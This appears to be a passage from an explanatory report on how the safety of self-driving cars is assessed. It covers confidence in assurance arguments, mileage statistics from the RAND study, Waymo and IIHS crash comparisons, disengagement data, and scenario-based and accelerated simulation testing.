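A different formula would not help this argument much. When Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined it, they classified the three lower claims as cumulative, because staff cannot respond to an attack that nobody has detected, so multiplication is the correct method. An extra leg would bring only a modest improvement. Suppose the developer added an independent source of evidence about monitoring as good as the original, which gave 60 per cent confidence. Doubt about monitoring would fall from 40 to 16 per cent, but confidence in the seven-day claim would rise only from 17 to 24 per cent, because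 the other components are still weak.

### Should anyone trust these numbers?

Critics object that assessors often have no solid basis for their probabilities, and that calculating with them makes guesses look like measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger. Before the Challenger shuttle disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Verbal estimates can mislead people too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

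Barrett and colleagues tried to make the probabilities less arbitrary by having language models act as a panel of experts. Others can repeat the procedure, but its estimates can still be wrong. Conservative Bayesian inference is more cautious because it uses only the prior beliefs that an assessor can justify and calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

Methods for quantifying confidence in an assurance argument can give absurd results even with reasonable inputs. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, NASA, 2016) reviews twelve such methods and gives counterexamples for nine. The other three could not be tested, because two had no worked example to start from and the third's example was unsuitable.

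Bloomfield and Rushby answer several of these counterexamples:

- **One bad claim among many.** If 19 lower claims have high confidence and one has very little, an average can still look good. With 19 claims at 99 per cent and one at 10 per cent, it is 94.6 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers must check the logic first and would reject the bad claim before anyone calculated an average. This works for a claim at 10 per cent, but reviewers might accept one at 70 per cent, and the average would then partly hide it.
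- **Splitting a claim.** Two claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. If the developer splits the stronger one into ten claims, each at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9 per cent although the evidence is the same. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, and argue that each smaller claim would have less evidence and so less confidence. A simpler answer is to weight claims by risk. If the ten new claims together keep the weight of the original, the average stays at 72.5 per cent.
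- **An ignored hazard list.** In one method, confidence that the system is safe fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent when confidence in the list of hazards fell from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the list as a side claim and multiply by it, so their result would fall almost to zero.

These replies show that the newer method avoids some known errors, but not that its results are accurate. Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, and found little such evidence for the methods they reviewed. One team had compared its calculations with the judgements of 31 master's students. Another had shown its method to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with mathematics and worked examples rather than a trial.

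The numbers are more useful for comparing improvements than for deciding whether to launch. In the taxi example, raising confidence in the simulation from 80 to 90 per cent would increase the final figure from 93.2 to 93.5 per cent. Raising confidence that day and night cover every case from 98 to 99 per cent would increase it to 94.2 per cent. On these figures, the developer should check whether the two cases cover sunset before improving the simulator. An assessor can repeat the comparison with other plausible figures to see whether the order changes.

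Few practitioners seem to work this way. For *How Do Practitioners Gain Confidence in Assurance Cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The most common methods were peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods, and some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". Interviewees also mentioned obstacles such as the extra work and a lack of guidance. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that simpler calculations will ease these concerns, but they recommend the calculations only as a supplement to reviews and the search for defeaters.

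## What can a million miles of driving show?

Road testing lets assessors count miles and crashes instead of relying on judgement alone. Waymo estimates that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), so a million miles is slightly more than one lifetime of driving. Most people have a few minor crashes in that time and never kill anyone. Assessors can therefore learn a good deal about common crashes from a million miles, but almost nothing about deaths.

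### From clean miles to a limit on the rate

The company with 500 robotaxis started from a permitted crash rate and worked out how far to drive. The same formula, e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, also works in the other direction and gives an upper bound on the rate after *n* miles without an event:

95 per cent upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/*n*

After a million miles without an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is 3 per million miles. If the developer has already set a limit *p* on the rate per mile, *n* miles without an event give a confidence of 1 − e^(−*pn*) that the true rate is below *p*.

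"Confidence" means something different here than it did for combined arguments. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence in a limit means that a car worse than the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean test. It doesn't mean that the car has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

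The value of a clean million miles depends on the human rate the developer wants to beat. The table uses three American averages for 2013 from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, and the rounded figure of 2 crashes per million miles from Bloomfield and colleagues. The highest rate is for crashes that people would typically report to the police in four areas where Waymo operates. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

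| Event | Human rate per million miles | Confidence after one clean million | Clean miles needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 1% | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 0.77 | 54% | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 1.9 | 85% | 1.6 million |
| Crash, rounded figure | 2 | 86% | 1.5 million |
| Police-reportable crash, four areas | 4.06 | 98% | 0.7 million |

For deaths, a bound of 3 per million miles is 275 times the human rate. A car as deadly as a human driver has a 99 per cent chance of driving a million miles without killing anyone, and a car ten times as deadly has a 90 per cent chance. On the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure, a million miles without a death therefore scores only 0.05 as evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver rather than ten times as deadly.

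The evidence on crashes is much stronger, but even a good car may not produce it. The IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car has only a 28 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a crash. After one crash, the upper bound rises from 3 to about 4.7 per million miles, already above the human rate of 4.06, and after two it is 6.3. A developer that plans to drive exactly a million miles will therefore probably get an inconclusive result, even if its cars crash less than a third as often as people do.

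### The RAND study

Kalra and Paddock began with Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, which drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015, nearly always with trained operators ready to take over. They had 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that the cars might have fewer property-damage-only crashes than human drivers, but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths. The rate was about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.2 to 5.6, so the cars could have been several times safer or several times more dangerous than human drivers.

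Kalra and Paddock then asked how many miles would be enough, and gave answers to three versions of the question:

| What the tester wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
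| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A tester needs about 96 events to measure a rate to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the fatality rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. No developer could collect this evidence before release, and nobody would want a test that involved so many deaths.

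The comparison with human drivers has its own formula. If *H* is the human rate and *λ* the car's true rate, the distance needed is:

*n* = *λ* × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(*H* − *λ*)]²

The value 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car better to 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a car that really is better. Because the difference between the two rates is squared, small improvements require far more miles to detect. The required distance rises from 11 billion miles if the cars cause 20 per cent fewer deaths to 215 billion miles if they cause 5 per cent fewer.

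A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, such as simulation, scenario tests and pilot projects. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with these methods, and recommended regulations that change as evidence comes in.

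In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure silly. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is correct, but a company with 100,000 driverless cars on public roads has already decided that they are safe enough to release. Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, had defended RAND's conclusion in the same discussion. He and Bev Littlewood had argued similarly in 1993 that flight tests before an airliner is certified add almost no support to a claim of one accident in a billion hours. Strigini accepted that a real developer has other evidence besides miles, and thought that leaving it out made RAND's reasoning less realistic.

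### What the formula takes for granted

The formula treats every mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Zhao and colleagues consider this an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, but some failures come in clusters. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when many Waymo cars froze and blocked major junctions. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day completes a million miles in ten days. It could easily do so without encountering a power cut, a snowstorm or the first day of school, so those miles would provide no evidence of how the cars cope with such events.

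The test roads must also resemble the roads where the cars will work. Suppose a developer drives a million miles without an event, 950,000 of them on quiet streets and 50,000 through busy junctions, and then opens a service that does half its driving through busy junctions. The 50,000 junction miles can only bound the rate there at 60 events per million miles. If all the risk is at junctions, the service could have up to 30 events per million miles, ten times the bound the developer calculated from the full million. The developer can avoid this problem by matching the test mileage to the planned service or by making a separate claim for each type of road.

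Software updates are harder to deal with. Bloomfield and colleagues think developers probably can't carry over test results from earlier versions of a learned component. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University whom Zipper interviewed, suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after every major update. Even Waymo's large fleet, which added about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, would have only about 17 million miles per version if it made a major update every month. If no one died in those 17 million miles, that would be evidence only that the death rate was below about 16 times the human rate of 2013.

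Resetting to zero is probably too strict for most updates, because a new version usually shares much with the old one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant rate may still be a fair first approximation if a separate safety system, which doesn't rely on machine learning, prevents most accidents and stays the same. The developer then has to show that the safety system does prevent most accidents, and that the update doesn't produce failures the system can't handle. Waymo told Zipper that every major update goes through rigorous testing and a readiness review. But in December 2025 it issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings of George Mason University suggested that a faulty update might have been responsible, and Waymo did not directly address her suggestion.

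Finally, the formula assumes complete records and the same definition of an event for driverless cars and human drivers. Human drivers don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the true rates for 2013 might be 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles, rather than the reported 77 and 190. Operators of driverless cars in the United States have to report far more, including any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property. Infobae counts 797 such reports from Waymo in six months. A direct comparison would therefore make the cars look much worse than they are. The federal reporting rules also changed in June 2025, according to Waymo's release notes (2025), so totals from before and after that date may not be fully comparable.

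### Why fewer disengagements do not prove safety

Because crashes are rare, people often count disengagements instead. A disengagement happens when a test driver takes over from the software, or when the software detects a problem and hands over control. California requires companies to report disengagements, and the rates have fallen quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the best company had 195 per million miles in 2016 and 76 in 2019.

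One of their examples shows how little such figures prove about crashes. From 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles, they conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles. That limit is more than 40 times their human figure of about 2. It is about what you would get by counting every disengagement as a crash, though most would not have ended in one. Google's simulations suggested that about one in five manual takeovers would have. If this applied to all disengagements, the 2019 rate would correspond to about 15 crashes per million miles, but nobody knows whether it applies when the software itself hands over control.

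A disengagement rate can fall without any improvement in the software. Suppose a car has 200 disengagements per million miles in cities and 20 on motorways. If its developer does 90 per cent of the testing in cities, the overall rate is 182. If the developer cuts the city share to 40 per cent, the rate falls to 92 with the same software. The published reports don't give the types of road. Test drivers may also intervene less as they come to trust the car, and some companies leave out takeovers they consider unnecessary.

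Zhao and colleagues add that better software can make test drivers less effective. A driver who has not had to intervene for weeks pays less attention and may miss the moment when they need to take over. The disengagement count then falls while dangerous situations go unrecorded. If regulators relied on the count, companies would also have a reason to discourage drivers from taking over.

Even an accurate trend describes only past versions. Ten updates may make the car safer, and the eleventh may still make it more dangerous. Anyone who extends the trend will not notice until failures occur. Zhao and colleagues recommend using disengagement trends to plan further testing and studying individual disengagements as near misses, but not using the trends to decide whether a car is safe enough.

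### What driverless fleets have shown so far

Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel, so its record consists of crashes rather than takeovers. Waymo (2023) reported its first significant reductions in injury crashes and police-reported crashes after about 7 million driverless miles. Waymo needed far fewer miles than the 161 million in RAND's table because the difference from human drivers was much larger than 20 per cent. A later peer-reviewed study covered 56 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than for human drivers.

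By the end of June 2026, the total was 271 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction for each type of crash and the number of crashes it believes its cars avoided. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the same figures for injury crashes. Together they make it possible to work out the approximate counts and the uncertainty due to chance:

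| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79–84% |

The intervals leave out any error in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is larger. Waymo estimates those figures from police reports and the distances people drive in its service areas, then applies a 32 per cent correction for unreported injury crashes. The correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

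The choice of benchmark matters much more to a developer with only a million miles. Waymo's estimate for human drivers works out at 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, whereas RAND's national figure was 0.77 reported injuries. Waymo's benchmark covers city streets and includes unreported crashes, which probably explains much of the gap. A million miles without an injury crash would give 98 per cent confidence that the car beats Waymo's benchmark, but only 54 per cent confidence that it beats RAND's. The developer therefore needs a side claim that its benchmark describes human driving on the roads where its cars will operate. Even with that claim, a car as good as Waymo's has only about a 50 per cent chance of driving a million miles without an injury crash.

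The IIHS reached similar conclusions independently in July 2026, using about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The uncertainty interval for the 68 per cent figure, allowing for chance alone, is roughly 60 to 76 per cent. To make the comparison fair, the researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and kept only 22 per cent of 736 reports from operators of automated vehicles. Another team might judge the crashes differently, but if twice as many of Waymo's had counted, its rate would still have been 37 per cent below the human rate.

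The overall result combines very different results from individual cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and 35 per cent below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent above, although the IIHS warned that the sample there was small. A good record in one city is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform in another.

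### Are the cars safer than people?

The sharpest dispute is over deaths. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though Zipper notes that the cars were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. But two crashes are far too few to give a reliable rate. The 95 per cent interval runs from one death in 18 million miles to one in more than 500 million, so the cars could be much deadlier than human drivers or much safer. The two rates are also counted differently, because the national figure counts each death once, while a fatal crash between two cars counts against the fleets of both.

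Raifman agrees that Waymo has not driven far enough for a clear answer, and so does Waymo. A fleet with two deaths would need to drive about 500 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below the American average. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. Clubic reports that even 271 million miles are not enough for Waymo to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo groups them with serious injuries, where the reduction is large, but that doesn't prove that deaths fell by the same proportion.

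Critics also question whether the comparison with human drivers is fair for other crashes. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Zipper that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also use faster and more dangerous roads. Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this by covering only surface streets. But Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's transport regulator, describes a permitted domain that includes freeways and roads with any speed limit. The published comparison supports a claim about city streets, and Waymo needs other evidence for the rest of that domain.

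Another objection is that the cars are often empty. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers. Koopman reasons that a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, while an ordinary taxi, counting the driver, carries one person half the time and two the other half. With an average of 0.5 people against 1.5, he would expect a third as much harm to occupants even if both drove equally well. This is a good reason to distrust the overall injury figures as a measure of driving skill, but it can't explain the results for people outside the car. Clubic reports 86 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, a 93 per cent reduction, which means about six or seven where human drivers would have had 92.

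Some critics cited by Infobae argue that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the results mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. The existing mix of cars and drivers is the right comparison if the acceptability objective is to make the roads safer, whether the improvement comes from the software or the sensors. That comparison is too lenient if the cars must match a careful and competent driver.

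Cummings objects that the figures don't show how much the cars depend on remote staff. Waymo replied that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry standards. The audit is relevant to the quality of the help but doesn't show how often the cars need it. The crash record depends on both the cars and the staff, so if Waymo doubled its fleet without hiring more staff, the earlier miles would be weaker evidence that the larger service is safe.

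In January, Liu also said he had not seen any unbiased, transparent analysis of the cars' safety. The IIHS study has since partly provided one, but it was possible only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Companies aren't required to publish this figure, and outsiders can count the crashes of those that don't but can't calculate a crash rate. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, said the current data is not good enough to keep monitoring driverless cars as services expand.

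## What can virtual testing show?

A million miles of driving include few dangerous situations, so developers also create them artificially. How much they learn from a test depends on which parts of it are real. The table is based on a 2020 comparison by Bloomfield and colleagues for TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on assuring self-driving vehicles.

| Type of test | What is real | Strengths | Weaknesses |
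|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | The driving software | Engineers can stage crashes without risk, vary the conditions freely, start early and record everything | Artificial sensor data, heavy computing needs, and no bumps, water or heat |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and its computer, sometimes the whole vehicle | Also tests the hardware, and people can take part at little risk | Partly artificial sensor data, and the vehicle may not actually move |
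| Test track | The vehicle and its surroundings, under the engineers' control | Real sensor data, including some surprises, with little risk to the public | Less control, and faults are harder to repeat and trace |
| Public roads | Everything | Real sensor data and real surprises | No control, more risk to other people, and faults are hard to repeat and trace |

The project's engineers tried two of these on a self-driving golf cart. They ran its software in a full simulation of an ordinary road. Then they put the cart on rollers in a laboratory and placed panels with pictures of cars or people in front of it.

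This simulation didn't give the same result each time, though engineers usually expect simulations to do so. The simulated lidar was so slow that the team used only the 30 degrees directly ahead. Even then, the computer needed a minute to process about 57 seconds of driving, so the delay kept growing. The timing also varied from run to run, so if a test came out differently after a software change, the engineers couldn't tell whether the change or the timing was responsible.

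Three problems appeared in the laboratory that had never occurred in the simulation. The camera software often failed to recognise the picture of a car, and labelled the whole panel a "bed". A single mistaken brake signal stopped the cart completely. The lidar, which was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, missed some obstacles there or misjudged their distance.

The "bed" result was partly due to the laboratory setup, because the panel had a lot of white space around the car. But the braking problem was a weakness in the cart's design that the simulation had not revealed. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that many of the problems were unrelated to machine learning and instead undermined confidence in the test equipment.

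### From scenarios to a crash rate

In scenario-based testing, engineers stage particular situations instead of simulating mile after mile of uneventful traffic. They can estimate a crash rate from the results in five steps:

1. Choose the scenarios, such as another car cutting in.
2. Estimate how often the car will meet each one per mile.
3. Simulate each scenario many times, varying details such as speeds and gaps in realistic proportions.
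4. Multiply the share of runs that end in a crash by the number of encounters per mile.
5. Add up the results.

The table does this for an invented car and three scenarios.

| Scenario | Met once every | Simulated runs | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in | 1,000 miles | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 10,000 miles | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
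| An oncoming car crosses the centre line | 100,000 miles | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | | 1.2 |

The rarest scenario contributes most of the risk. The cut-ins add nothing to the estimate because none of the 10,000 runs ended in a crash, but that doesn't prove that the car never crashes in a cut-in. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95 per cent upper bound on the crash rate is 3 in 10,000 cut-ins. With one cut-in every 1,000 miles, that is 3 crashes per 10 million miles. To get the same bound from road testing, the developer would need to drive 10 million miles without a cut-in crash.

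That result depends on the estimate of how often cut-ins happen. If other cars actually cut in once every 100 miles, the bound rises tenfold, to 3 crashes per million miles, and more simulation will not reduce the error. A scenario missing from the list can cause an even larger error. If a mattress falls off a lorry ahead of the car once every 200,000 miles and the car always hits it, that adds 5 crashes per million miles, four times the total in the table.

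Recorded traffic helps make the details of a test realistic. Henry Liu, who questioned Waymo's comparison with human drivers, has developed a testing method with colleagues at Michigan and elsewhere. They used 11,701 cut-ins from a public driving dataset to find realistic combinations of speed and distance. But the number of cut-ins also depends on how the car being tested drives. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, point out that a car can reduce its exposure by not lingering in other drivers' blind spots. A test that begins when the other car starts to move across can't measure how well the car avoids cut-ins in this way.

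Engineers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In *ViSTA*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2021) tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They measured collisions, distances and speeds automatically, but left the final judgement to experts. In one test, Apollo avoided a collision by braking for a car that failed to give way, but it reacted so suddenly that it could have caused another collision behind it.

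### What a pass in a driving test means

The Michigan method begins with something like a human driving test. The team chose 14 skills, such as responding to another vehicle cutting in, turning right and stopping for a red light. These skills are relevant to types of crash that made up 63 per cent of those reported in the surrounding county in 2021.

For each skill, the engineers staged 33 to 99 cases and ran each one three times. They graded the cut-ins by how hard the car would have to brake. In the high-risk cases, it had to brake harder than about 99 per cent of human drivers had in recorded cut-ins. The engineers excluded cases where a crash was unavoidable.

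*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware, a free driving program that many researchers use. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crossing in 79 per cent of runs. It also failed unprotected left turns, although it crashed in fewer than 3 per cent of those runs, because a single collision was enough to fail. This strict pass mark does not distinguish an occasional error from a nearly constant one.

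A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. Autoware avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases. If the engineers had picked those cases at random, they could rule out only failure rates above about 8 per cent. Liu and colleagues make a much broader claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car avoids collisions throughout the scenario. They assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and they place hard cases closer together than easy ones.

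This assumption is reasonable for braking, because a car that can stop for a gap of 10 m can usually stop for 11 m, but it is less reasonable for software faults. In another part of the same study, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout when a merging car was in a very particular position relative to it, but would have passed the test if that position had been slightly different.

### How to make rare dangers common

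Engineers can simulate whole trips through realistic traffic to find such faults and measure a crash rate. Most of those trips are uneventful, which wastes computing time. In accelerated testing, engineers make dangerous events more frequent and then correct the result for the added frequency, a method statisticians call importance sampling.

Suppose one trip in 10,000 includes a dangerous cut-in, and the car crashes in 5 per cent of those cases. The true rate is 5 crashes per million trips, so engineers would have to simulate 10 million ordinary trips to see about 50 crashes. If they instead put a dangerous cut-in into one trip in ten, they need only 10,000 trips to get about 1,000 cut-ins and the same 50 crashes. Because cut-ins are now 1,000 times more common than in reality, the engineers count each crash as a thousandth of a crash. That gives 0.05 crashes in 10,000 trips, or 5 per million,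 the true rate.

The general formula for the crash rate per trip, after *n* simulated trips, is:

crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum of *w* over all trips that ended in a crash

The weight *w* is the probability of that trip in normal traffic, divided by its probability in the test.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that adding a few dangerous manoeuvres to otherwise normal traffic greatly reduced the test mileage required. The current version of their program checks at every moment which nearby vehicle could most plausibly cause a crash. It makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely and lets the others drive normally.

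The best-known experiment is by Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding vehicles by trial and error, using only the dangerous moments from simulated driving. This made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic. At 1,000 times faster, 10,000 simulated miles are equivalent to 10 million miles in ordinary simulated traffic. The team also drove a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic.

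For the 2026 study, Liu and colleagues had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. They estimated that the program crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Crashes this frequent made the rate easy to estimate. Ordinary simulation would have produced about 96 crashes in 32,000 miles, enough for a fairly precise estimate. A car as good as a human driver would have to cover 32 million miles to produce that many, so the speed-up would matter much more in testing it.

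The laps also revealed faults that nobody was looking for. The team reported the roundabout problem to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. When Autoware had right of way, it did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were in its path. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was approaching a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic lights, a problem the developers already listed in their manual.

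Accelerated testing works less well for failures that nobody expects. The Michigan program uses a model of human driving to estimate which manoeuvres are dangerous, so it creates situations that would be difficult for a person. A driverless car may also fail where a person would not. Suppose the car in the earlier example also crashes on one ordinary trip in 10,000, perhaps because it misreads a shadow. That would be 100 crashes per million trips, twenty times as many as the cut-ins cause. But the test included only about 9,000 ordinary trips, so it had a 40 per cent chance of missing this fault.

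### Do scenario tests have a statistical foundation?

Many developers use scenario tests without calculating a crash rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that this leaves several basic questions unanswered.

To decide when to stop virtual testing, engineers often set a coverage target, such as testing every combination of road type, weather and speed range. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2020) reviews the use of such targets in research up to August 2019 and presents coverage as a practical way to search an effectively infinite number of possible inputs. But the target depends on arbitrary choices. If engineers divide speeds up to 60 mph into steps of 10 mph, they need six tests to cover them all, but with steps of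 5 mph they need twelve. Even complete coverage does not reveal the remaining risk, because it shows only which conditions the engineers have tried.

Finding more faults may not make a car much safer if those faults rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems, in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

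In their model, scenario tests can be better or worse than random driving. Suppose a fault affects 1 per cent of cut-ins and nothing else, and engineers can run 10,000 tests. They could divide the tests equally among 100 types of scenario, or draw them at random from normal traffic.

| Share of cut-ins in normal traffic | Chance of finding the fault with equal shares | Chance with random traffic |
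|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 63% | 10% |
| 1 in 5 encounters | 63% | Almost 100% |

Scenario tests are much better than random traffic at finding the fault when cut-ins are rare. When cut-ins are common, random traffic is better, and the fault matters more because it causes 200 times as many failures.

Developers can reply that they run scenario tests to find faults, not to measure risk. That is a good defence of the tests as an engineering tool, but it doesn't make the results evidence of a low crash rate in a safety case. Zhao and colleagues want developers to keep using scenario tests, but to combine them with information about how often each scenario occurs.

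The Michigan method is a more substantial answer because it produces a crash rate, and engineers can stop testing once the estimate is precise enough. Liu and colleagues agree that tests of predetermined scenarios are not sufficient. Their correction only accounts for having made dangerous events more common in the simulation, so if the simulated drivers jump red lights half as often as real ones, the corrected crash rate will still be wrong.

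Other researchers are trying to make the list of scenarios more complete. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a program that uses language models running on a laptop. One model proposes scenarios from a description of the system, its requirements and its surroundings, and a separate model criticises them. The program then runs the improved scenarios in a simulator. If a scenario exposes a weakness, the program generates similar ones. Otherwise, it generates different ones.

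Hodge and colleagues report that their program found more unusual cases and more hazards than the methods they compared it with. It also keeps records that a developer can cite in a safety case. The program should help with cases like the mattress on the motorway, if one of its models suggests it. But the developer still needs real traffic data to find out whether mattresses fall once every 200,000 miles or once every 200 million.

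### How to show that a simulator is credible

Regulators want evidence that a simulator can be trusted. The EU regulation on automated driving, as adopted in 2022, requires manufacturers to assess what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the purpose. Accuracy is the hardest to assess, and the assessment has to cover both the simulated sensors and the other simulated road users.

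Many tests avoid the sensor problem by leaving the sensors out. The simulator that Piazzoni and colleagues used could give the driving software the exact position of every object. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the same information. Their estimate of one crash every 330 miles therefore describes a car that never overlooks anyone, and the same car with real cameras might do worse. Such a test can support a claim about the car's decisions, but in the safety case for the invented taxi, it could not support the claim that the camera misses at most 2 in 100 pedestrians.

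To include the sensors in a virtual test, a developer needs realistic artificial images. Liu and colleagues suggest using newer tools from the chip company Nvidia, including world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings how a scene looks and changes. These could also make simulated people behave more naturally over long periods, although the team thinks this needs much more research. A learned simulator needs its own validation. If the recordings contain no wheelchair users, for instance, the simulator may depict them badly. A driving program trained on the same recordings may have the same gap, and the test is then unlikely to expose it.

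The Michigan team checked its simulation of other road users by comparing crash rates. Its simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan had 3.00. This close match is weak evidence that the simulated drivers behave like real ones, because the team had adjusted the simulator to match crash statistics. Simulated drivers crash when they briefly overlook a nearby vehicle. The engineers changed how often different errors occurred and reran the simulation until the mix of crashes resembled the real one.

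A stronger check would use data not used in the adjustment, such as crashes from another city. The team also published the simulator's traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but had no real measurements to compare them with.

The team also drove Autoware around the real Mcity in a Lincoln saloon, while a computer added virtual traffic, and saw crashes consistent with those in the simulation. In one, the car braked too late for a virtual driver who had run a red light. This shows that the same weaknesses appear in a real vehicle with real brakes and steering. But the team again gave the software the exact positions of the other vehicles, so these runs didn't test the sensors. A few laps are also too little driving to confirm a crash rate.

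The team also tested a Tesla with its own cameras, using robotic platforms to move a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases. Ten passes in randomly chosen cases would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Liu and colleagues present the results only as a demonstration that outsiders can run such tests.

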